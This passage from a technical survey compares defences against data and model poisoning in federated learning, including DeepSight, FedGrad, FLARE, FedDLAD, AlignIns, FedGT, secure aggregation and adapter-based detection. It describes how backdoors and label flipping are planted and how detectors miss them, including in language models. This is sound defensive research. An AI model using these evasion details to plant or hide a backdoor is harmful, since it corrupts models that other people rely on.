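However, the evidence that the earlier layers can learn a backdoor on their own is weak. In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) froze the output layer of the attackers' models, so that only the earlier layers could learn the backdoor. The models did not learn it, even with 90% poisoned data and up to 100,000 epochs of training. This test used only network traffic from household devices, and an image classifier that already has well-developed features for the target class might behave differently.

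### When a backdoor still shows

A backdoor is easier to see when the attacker poisons a large share of its data and gives all the poisoned examples the same label. The experiments in *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, poison 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. If the poisoned and clean examples both come equally from ten classes, and the poisoned ones all receive one target label, that label makes up 38% of the client's labels instead of 10%. The target bias then has a gradient of −0.28 at the first step with an untrained model, more than five times as large as in the dog example.

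Rieger and colleagues argue that poisoning a lot of data makes an attacker's updates look different from honest ones, while poisoning only a little leaves a weak backdoor that the honest clients outweigh in the average. Attackers can compensate by scaling up their updates, but the server can prevent this by clipping, which shrinks every update that exceeds a certain length. DeepSight therefore combines final-layer inspection with clipping.

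### DeepSight: how concentrated are the labels?

For each class, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes in the bias and all the weights of the class row. This sum is the row's update energy, E_c. The server then squares the energies and divides by their total:

$$C_c = \frac{E_c^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

The result does not change if an attacker scales its whole update. Classes that are common in a client's training data tend to have higher values, so the values give a rough picture of the client's labels.

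The server next counts the classes whose value exceeds a set fraction of the client's highest value. The fraction is 1% for models with at least 100 classes and one divided by the number of classes for models with fewer classes. A client is suspicious if its count is at most half the median count.

Suppose an attacker's update to a ten-class model has an energy of 10 for the target row, 4 for the source row and 2 for each of the others. The squares are 100, 16 and 4, and the cut-off is a tenth of the highest, or 10, so only the target and source rows count. If most clients train on all the classes about equally and have a count of ten, the limit is five, and the attacker's count of two is low enough to be treated as suspicious.

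An honest client that holds only one class would be suspicious for the same reason. With an untrained model, its own class row changes nine times as much as each of the others, which gives a count of one. DeepSight reduces such mistakes by judging groups of similar clients together. It clusters the clients in three ways:

- by the normalised energies of their final-layer rows;
- by the angles between their final-layer bias updates;
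- by how much each client's model changes the global model's predictions on 20,000 random inputs.

The server combines the results into one set of clusters and rejects a cluster if at least a third of its members are suspicious. It clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them. In the last round, it averages each cluster separately and gives each client its own cluster's model. Attackers that escaped the filter then cannot affect the final model of honest clients in other clusters.

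Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on a model that suggests the next word in Reddit posts, with 10 attackers among 100 clients, and on a system that detects malicious network traffic, with 25 attackers among 100. Without a defence, both backdoors worked every time. DeepSight reduced their success rate to zero, rejected every attacker and kept every honest client.

On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, DeepSight lowered backdoor success from 100% to zero. Only 80% of the clients its filter accepted were honest, the same share as among all clients, so the filter apparently removed nobody. Clipping or averaging the clusters separately must have stopped the attack. On MNIST, however, the filter found every attacker.

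In tests on the network traffic, the filter found none of the attackers when they poisoned only 5% of their data. At both 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of 25 attackers, although another set of results in the same paper lists perfect detection at 10%. The other defences still stopped the backdoor each time.

The filter also did poorly when the backdoor had to cover varied inputs, because the attackers' data was then less concentrated on a few labels. The table shows how often the model accepted malicious traffic as normal, averaged over nine kinds of device. The columns give the number of phases of a malware attack that the backdoor had to cover.

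| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping alone | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter alone | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSight, complete | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor, which clipping barely affected. The filter was almost useless with 13 phases, but clipping removed most of the damage. Final-layer inspection is therefore most useful against backdoors that are concentrated enough to survive clipping.

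### FedGrad: two filters on the final layer

DeepSight has to run every client's model on random inputs. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using mainly the final layer's gradients, which it filters in two ways.

Attackers with the same goal often resemble one another more than honest clients with skewed data do, and the "soft" filter uses this to detect them. It subtracts the average from each client's final-layer weights and scores the client by the cosine similarity between the result and the average gradient. The server averages each client's scores over the rounds and flags every client above the median, or above 0.5 if the median is higher.

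Honest clients become more alike as training progresses, so after some rounds the server adds a "hard" filter. The filter sums the weight gradients in each class row to get one number per class, then compares these sums and the bias gradients across clients. K-means then divides the clients into two groups. The server finds the client whose whole model is closest to its nearest neighbours and treats that client's group as honest.

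Summing a row discards information about the pictures, because two pictures with different features but the same total have the same effect on the sum. The sums, like the biases, therefore mostly reflect which labels the client used.

The tests covered edge-case backdoors, which use rare inputs such as the Southwest Airlines planes in the earlier example, and backdoors with artificial triggers. With 25% of clients malicious, FedGrad reduced the success rate of a basic edge-case attack from 71.4% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.0% to 8.0% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. With 40% of clients malicious, it reduced the success rate of a trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 2.2%. In all three tests, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy without a defence.

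These attackers were fairly conspicuous, since about a third of their data was poisoned in the CIFAR-10 edge-case tests. FedGrad also flagged many honest clients. The next table gives average detection rates over 100 rounds of an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10:

| Filter | Detection recall | False-positive rate | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter alone | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
| Hard filter alone | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
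| Flagged by either | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| FedGrad, complete | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

The soft filter's cut-off makes a high false-positive rate unavoidable. On average, 2.5 of the ten clients in each round are attackers, but the filter flags about five. Even if it caught every attacker, it would also flag about a third of the honest clients. The complete method reduces mistakes by pardoning clients with a good record, which the published settings define as being flagged in fewer than a third of their rounds. This could also benefit an attacker that behaves honestly most of the time.

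The soft filter missed only 5% of attackers, yet the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time. A detector with high recall can therefore fail to protect the model, especially when training by honest clients does little to undo a backdoor.

### The bias check

Scoring clients by their biases alone gives similar results. In the CIFAR-10 model that Wilkerson and colleagues examined, each update contained 536,768 weights and 842 biases, and the ten biases of the final layer clearly separated attackers from honest clients when the data was evenly divided. Their check also reduced backdoor success from 100% to 0.7% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 43.2% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 with a different network, ResNet-9.

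The bias check also stopped a backdoor whose trigger was divided among four of 40 clients, so that no client trained on the complete pattern. The attack's success rate fell from 66.0% to 4.5%. Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates, reduced it to 4.9% and kept accuracy higher, at 77.0% compared with 72.8% for the bias check.

It is unclear how small a trace these results required, because the paper states in one place that attackers poisoned half their source-class examples and in another that they poisoned half of all their data. In a balanced ten-class dataset, these would be 5% and 50% of the labels. With naturally skewed data, the biases of attackers and honest clients overlapped, which may explain why the check failed there against larger numbers of attackers.

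### Backdoors that survived

FoolsGold, a final-layer defence that gives less weight to clients with similar final-layer updates, did much worse in some tests. In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang tested it on four image datasets with 20% of clients malicious. At α = 0.5 and α = 1, backdoor success was 82–99%, compared with 81–100% without a defence. In six edge-case tests by Nguyen and colleagues, backdoor success was 66–81% with FoolsGold.

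FoolsGold may have failed in these cases because it handled a trace in the final layer incorrectly, not because the trace was absent. In the tests by Rieger and colleagues, it stopped the backdoor in the word-suggestion model and flagged no honest clients. On network traffic, where many honest clients had similar data, FoolsGold never stopped the backdoor, and two thirds of the clients it flagged were honest.

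Survival rates reported in papers that propose new attacks need to be read with particular care. Dao and colleagues found that the code for 3DFed, an attack meant to evade defences, calculated DeepSight's cluster distances incorrectly. The error made DeepSight much worse at detecting attackers, so 3DFed's reported success against DeepSight is unreliable. They also corrected a mistake in the code for another attack, A3FL, which then became much weaker.

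Differences in the set-up matter too. Some studies let an attacker take part in a single round, and others in every round over a long period. Some give all the attackers the same dataset, which Dao and colleagues found can greatly affect how well an attack works and how long it lasts. Shared data probably also makes the attackers' updates more alike, which would help detectors that look for similar clients. A survival rate from one set-up may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

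### Comparing features instead of parameters

If the earlier layers carry the backdoor, a server can look for changes in the features they produce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do this in *FLARE* with the penultimate layer, which outputs the features that the final layer receives. The server runs every client's model on a small set of examples, perhaps only ten, and collects these features.

FLARE then compares each pair of clients using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how similar the feature lists are within each client's set relative to how similar they are between the two sets. A value near zero means the two models represent the examples in much the same way. The server counts how often each client is among the others' nearest neighbours and turns the counts into trust scores, which set the clients' weights in the average. FLARE assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

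Comparing the features that models produce can reveal differences that comparing their parameters would miss, because models with similar parameters can produce quite different features. In an example with Fashion-MNIST, the features from poisoned models clustered separately from those of honest models. Wang and colleagues report that FLARE, which uses this approach, reduced attack success more than existing defences, against both semantic and artificial triggers.

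The server does not know the trigger, so its examples normally do not contain it. FLARE can therefore detect a backdoor only if the backdoor also changes the features of ordinary inputs. The server also needs a source of examples, which could be a trusted client. *PenTiDef* (2026), a defence for industrial networks, describes a related method, FedCC, that compares penultimate layers without such examples but may be unstable when clients hold different kinds of data.

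### Checking the whole model

FedDLAD needs no data at the server. It computes the cosine distances between the clients' complete models and scores each client with the connectivity-based outlier factor. This algorithm links a client to its nearest neighbours in a chain and compares the average length of the links with the averages for its neighbours' chains. A client with unusually long links is an outlier, and the server places it in an untrusted group.

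The server then checks every parameter of every update. If a value lies too far outside the middle half of the clients' values, the server reverses its sign. For example, if most clients change a parameter by about 0.1 and an attacker changes it by −2, the server replaces −2 with 2. The reversed value works against the attacker's goal, but the server also reverses unusual values from honest clients. Finally, the server readmits some untrusted clients whose corrected updates point in a similar direction to the trusted average.

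Ding and colleagues measured how much each step contributed. The table gives backdoor success rates:

| Data | Step | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Outlier factor alone | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Skewed | Outlier factor alone | 96.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| Skewed | With sign reversal | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Skewed | FedDLAD, complete | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

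The outlier factor was computed from the whole model, but much like final-layer scores, it worked almost perfectly when clients had similar data and failed when they did not. Correcting individual parameters provided most of the protection. With evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the complete method also reduced the success rate of a backdoor with a divided trigger from 86.0% to 0.2%, and the success rate of an attack that combined a single scaled-up update with a limit on its length from 76.4% to 0.2%.

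*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposes AlignIns, a defence that detects attackers from the direction of their whole updates. AlignIns computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model, as CosDetect does for the final layer. A small malicious change can have almost no effect on this similarity, because so many other parameters contribute to it.

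AlignIns therefore also uses the signs of the largest changes. For each parameter, the server finds the sign that most clients share. It then takes the k largest changes in each client's update and calculates the fraction whose signs match the majority. If k is 1,000 and 800 of those changes have the majority sign, the client's score is 0.8. Ignoring the smaller changes reduces the noise from the many parameters that hardly matter.

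The server excludes clients whose similarity or sign score is unusually high or low. It measures how unusual a score is by subtracting the median and dividing by the standard deviation, which several attackers can still inflate to hide one another. A stricter cut-off would catch more attackers but also exclude more honest clients.

After filtering, AlignIns clips the remaining updates to their median length, because checking an update's direction cannot show whether it has been scaled. Xu and colleagues report that AlignIns protects against several recent backdoor attacks better than existing defences do, with both evenly distributed and skewed data. Like FedDLAD, it needs every client's complete update but no examples at the server.

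### Untargeted model poisoning

An attacker who wants to make the whole model inaccurate often leaves a trace in the final layer. Reversing or randomising the complete update, for example, changes that layer too. CosDetect's results against crafted updates, described earlier, show that inspecting this layer can be enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy.

An attacker who controls the parameters a client returns can do the damage in other layers, and may not need to change many parameters. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes a method that alters only a small fraction of an update to stay hidden. If that fraction lies in the earlier layers, a score based only on the final layer won't detect it.

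Checking the length and direction of the whole update, as in Han and colleagues' two-stage check, suits this threat better, but small changes can still be hard to detect among millions of parameters. Testing how the clients' models behave avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on two untargeted attacks whose updates push the global model away from the direction of honest training, and report that it defended against them. A server with labelled examples can check for untargeted attacks by measuring accuracy, which they lower, but a successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

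## What the method requires of the model and the server

To score clients by their final layers, the server must be able to read each client's update, which it can't do in systems that hide updates with cryptography. The clients must also train a final layer with one row per class, a condition many language models don't meet.

### Secure aggregation

Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *DisAgg* (2026), a proposal for a more efficient protocol, describes how the standard version works:

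1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret key and uses it to generate the same list of random numbers, called a mask.
2. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. The server adds up the masked updates. Each mask occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the masks cancel.

Suppose clients A, B and C change the dog bias by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 7. If the first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it, the server receives 3.3, 1.9 and −4.8. These add up to 0.4, the same total as the unmasked changes. Real masks are far larger random numbers, so the server learns nothing about a client's change from its masked value alone.

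If a client loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by having clients exchange shares of their secrets in advance. The server can then reconstruct the missing masks if more than half of the clients finish the round. Each client also adds a second mask of its own, which protects its update even if the server reconstructs the shared ones.

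Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, so the server can't compute any score that compares clients. The masked updates it receives have random lengths and angles, and a sum of 0.4 across three clients could come from three honest clients or from two honest clients and an attacker.

### Testing groups of clients

One compromise is to show the server only the summed updates of small groups of clients. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four and used secure aggregation within each group. The server tests each group's combined model for signs of an attack. If the only two groups that fail have one client in common, that client is probably the attacker. Because the tests can be wrong, the server uses all eight results to estimate how likely each client is to be malicious.

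For label flipping, the test combines a principal component analysis of the source class's row in the final layer with the group's source-class recall, which the server measures on 100 labelled examples. The test was wrong for about 5% of groups on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10, both evenly divided. It was wrong for about 20% on a skewed collection of skin images, where the attackers relabelled melanomas as moles. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute some of these errors to honest clients whose unusual data made their group's model worse.

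The clients have only as much privacy as secure aggregation would give them in a group of four, rather than 15. The testing round takes about twice as much communication as an ordinary secure round, although the researchers ran it only once during training. The method also needs some groups without attackers, because it flags every client if all the groups fail. The researchers designed this grouping for at most five attackers.

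An earlier method masks all but the last parameters of each group's model. The server compares the visible parameters with those of the global model and drops groups whose parameters differ too much, but it can't identify individual attackers.

### Computing scores under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) combines it with masks and two servers that must not collude. Each client sends its masked update to one server and the seed that generates the mask to the other. Together, the servers run a version of FLTrust, computing the update's length and its cosine similarity to the reference update. When up to 40% of clients were malicious, the global model was about as accurate as with FLTrust on readable updates.

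The calculations are slow. A modular exponentiation, a basic operation on encrypted numbers, took 2.9 milliseconds, about 58,000 times as long as an ordinary multiplication. The uncompressed design needs roughly one exponentiation per client for each parameter in every round. With 20 clients, performing them one at a time would take about seven and a half days per round for a whole ResNet-18, but five minutes for its final layer.

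Qin and colleagues made the computation 25 to 35 times faster by compressing the whole update with a random projection, which approximately preserves lengths and angles. Two updates that are almost parallel therefore remain almost parallel, so the label-flipping signal is still diluted. Extracting the final layer before compressing would avoid this, but they did not test it.

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, support several defences with two or more servers, and keep updates private unless all the servers collude. Clients multiply their encrypted updates by a shared secret number. The servers can then decrypt intermediate results and compare them without learning the true values. The cost depends on how many comparisons the defence makes, as these figures for 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers show:

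| Defence | Comparison | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Each client with a reference update | 0.26 GB |
| Trimmed mean | All clients' values for each parameter | 2.26 GB |
| Krum | Every pair of clients | 13.03 GB |

The final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has about a twentieth as many parameters, but the saving would probably be less than twentyfold. In a test of a simpler defence, reducing the model from 500,000 to 100,000 parameters only halved the data each client sent.

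The intermediate results can also reveal something about the clients' data. To compute the trimmed mean, the servers must determine which of two clients changed each parameter more. For the final-layer biases, this order suggests which client has more examples of a class.

### What readable updates reveal

The gradients used to detect false labels also reveal a client's true labels. By the gradient formula, only examples of a class can make its bias gradient negative. If a clinic's bias gradient for "melanoma" is negative after one training step, at least one of its images has that label, but a positive gradient does not rule the label out.

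*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) used this property to attack a model that classifies sketches. The server recovered every class the client held from an update based on one training step and five drawings, although the attack worked only for a narrow range of settings. Combining updates gave much better protection. The server recovered 87.5% of the label counts from one client's update but only 75.0% from the combined update of five or ten clients, less than the 80.0% it would have scored by assuming equal counts.

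The weights can also reveal how common each class is. *EC-LDA* (2025) gives a formula for estimating label counts, which for one pass through the data becomes

$$q_c \approx \bar{p}_c - \frac{G_c}{\bar{S}}$$

where q_c is the share of examples labelled c, p̄_c is the model's average probability for that class, G_c is the sum of the weight gradients in its row, and S̄ is the average sum of an example's features. The server has to estimate p̄_c and S̄, because it can't run the model on the client's data. *Fed-Listing* (2026) instead trains an attack model on simulated federated runs and uses it to infer label proportions from last-layer updates. Both studies concern graph networks, which process data such as links between people.

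AntiFLipper's class counts reveal a client's exact label mix. If the client is a hospital, the counts could be the number of patients with each diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues suggest hiding them with secure aggregation, which would give the server only the totals across clients. The server would send back its accuracy estimate for each class, and each client would compute its own residual and return a single number. This would protect only the reports, because the server would still need to read the updates for the final-layer check.

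Secure aggregation does not always hide labels either. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) describes how a dishonest server can send clients modified models that let it recover their labels from the summed gradients.

### Regression

The analysis by Jebreel and colleagues assumes a classifier with one output per class, softmax probabilities and cross-entropy loss. A regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a house price, usually has a single output z. With the squared-error loss ½(z − y)², where y is the true value, the gradient of its only row is

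$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (z - y)\,h$$

If an attacker adds an amount s to every price, the average gradient shifts by −s times the average features. This shift is a trace of the attack, but the final layer has no separate source and target rows to compare with unaffected ones.

Honest differences between clients can look like poisoning. Suppose the model predicts €300,000 for the houses of two clients. An honest client's houses are worth €360,000, while the other client's are worth €300,000 but reported as €360,000. Both clients have errors of −€60,000, and if their houses have similar features, their gradients are similar too. Unlike a classifier's errors, these errors have no upper limit, so false values can have an unlimited effect on the gradient.

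### Language models

The final layer of a language model that generates text has one row for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each position in a training text is an example, and its label is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 features, the final layer has 38.4 million weights, more than three times as many as a whole ResNet-18. Updates from honest clients who write about different subjects can differ in thousands of rows.

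Some models also use the final layer's table to represent the tokens they read. A row then changes when its token appears anywhere in the text, not only when the token is the correct answer.

Poisoned text may contain no false labels. If an attacker trains the model on fluent text that recommends a dangerous medicine, the label at each position is still the token that comes next. A backdoor that favours a few chosen words is easier to detect, which may explain why DeepSight caught every attacker in its tests on a word-suggestion model.

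A language model that classifies text normally has a small final layer with one row per class, so the usual methods apply. In *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense*, Berns, Akai and colleagues (2025) instead examined the six main processing layers (transformer layers) of DistilBERT, a small language model. For each layer they computed eight statistics, including the mean, the standard deviation and the number of weights more than one standard deviation from the mean. They trained standard classifiers to recognise abnormal training from these 48 numbers.

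In 20 runs, ten clients trained DistilBERT on IMDB film reviews. In half of the runs, one client had wrong labels on 10% of its data. Classifiers distinguished normal from abnormal training with 93–98% accuracy, compared with 69–82% when they used only one weight from each layer. Statistics from layers near the output tended to be more useful, though every layer contributed.

The classifiers only judged whether an attack was taking place, so these results do not show that the method can find the poisoned client. The classifiers also needed examples of poisoned training, and Berns and colleagues did not test the method on skewed data. The accuracy may also be inflated. The published figures for the single-weight method are consistent with a test set of 39 cases, which is more than the number of runs, so rounds from the same run may have appeared in both the training and test data.

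### Adapters and frozen layers

Large models are expensive to train in full, so clients may use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adjusts it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full weight matrix. If the final layer is frozen and has no adapter, every client's final-layer update is zero, so the server has nothing to score.

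False labels still affect the adapters in earlier layers. The gradient that training passes back to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,w_c$$

Changing a label from the source class to the target class adds w_source − w_target to this gradient. A training step therefore pushes the example's features towards the target row and away from the source row. This push reaches the adapters through any layers in between, so the adapters have no separate row for each class.

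*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Horus, a system that detects poisoning from the adapters. Horus computes the singular values of the adapter matrix A, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. It scores each client on how evenly these values are spread and what share the five largest account for. Horus flags a client as suspicious if its values are unusually concentrated or unusually even. Singular values do not depend on the size of the original layer, so the server can compare clients with different kinds of network.

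They also don't capture direction, which seriously limits their use for detecting label flipping. For example, reversing the sign of every number in A leaves the score unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested Horus on image classifiers with ten clients, two of them malicious, and put adapters on the first and final layers. They did not test language models or a frozen final layer. With label flipping on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.7% at α = 0.1 and 57.4% at α = 0.5, both two to three percentage points above the best of eight other defences. Under a different attack, accuracy was 48.4% when Horus computed its scores from A and 37.6% when it used B, which varied more among honest clients.

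The researchers report no detection rates. Their suggested cut-off is the 95th percentile of the scores, so with ten clients Horus can reject at most one per round, even though two are malicious. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from how it combines the remaining adapters.

The opposite arrangement, freezing everything except the final layer, suits final-layer detection much better. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained their whole sketch classifier centrally, then had clients train only the final layer, which held 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network. Each client's update therefore consisted entirely of the final layer, so clients could not insert a backdoor into earlier layers.

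With half the clients malicious, a backdoor still succeeded 31.3% of the time, although label flipping worked only when attackers relabelled most of their source-class data. FLTrust, using 1,000 labelled drawings at the server, reduced the success rate of the backdoor to 4.0% and that of label flipping from 12.6% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data.

### Computing cost

To compare computing costs, Rahman and colleagues gave several defences the same 20 ResNet-18 updates and measured the server's work on one processor:

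| Method | Client parameters it compares | Server time |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFLipper | Final layer | 173 ms |
| Plain averaging | None | 183 ms |
| LFighter | Final layer | 214 ms |
| Median | Whole model | 1,599 ms |
| FLAME | Whole model | 3,465 ms |
| Multi-Krum | Whole model | 4,109 ms |

These times include combining the updates. AntiFLipper is slightly faster than plain averaging, but the difference is within the normal variation, so its checks add almost nothing to the server's work. Multi-Krum takes about 24 times as long because it compares all 190 pairs of clients across 11.2 million parameters. Comparing the same pairs on the final layer alone would require fewer than one million parameter comparisons in total.

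With 20 clients, AntiFLipper is only about four seconds faster per round than Multi-Krum, which saves less than seven minutes over 100 rounds. The difference matters more in large systems. With 1,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum would take about three hours if its time grew in proportion to the number of pairs of clients, while AntiFLipper would take about nine seconds if its time grew in proportion to the number of clients. Neither method reduces the amount of data clients send, because the server still needs each client's whole model to compute the average.
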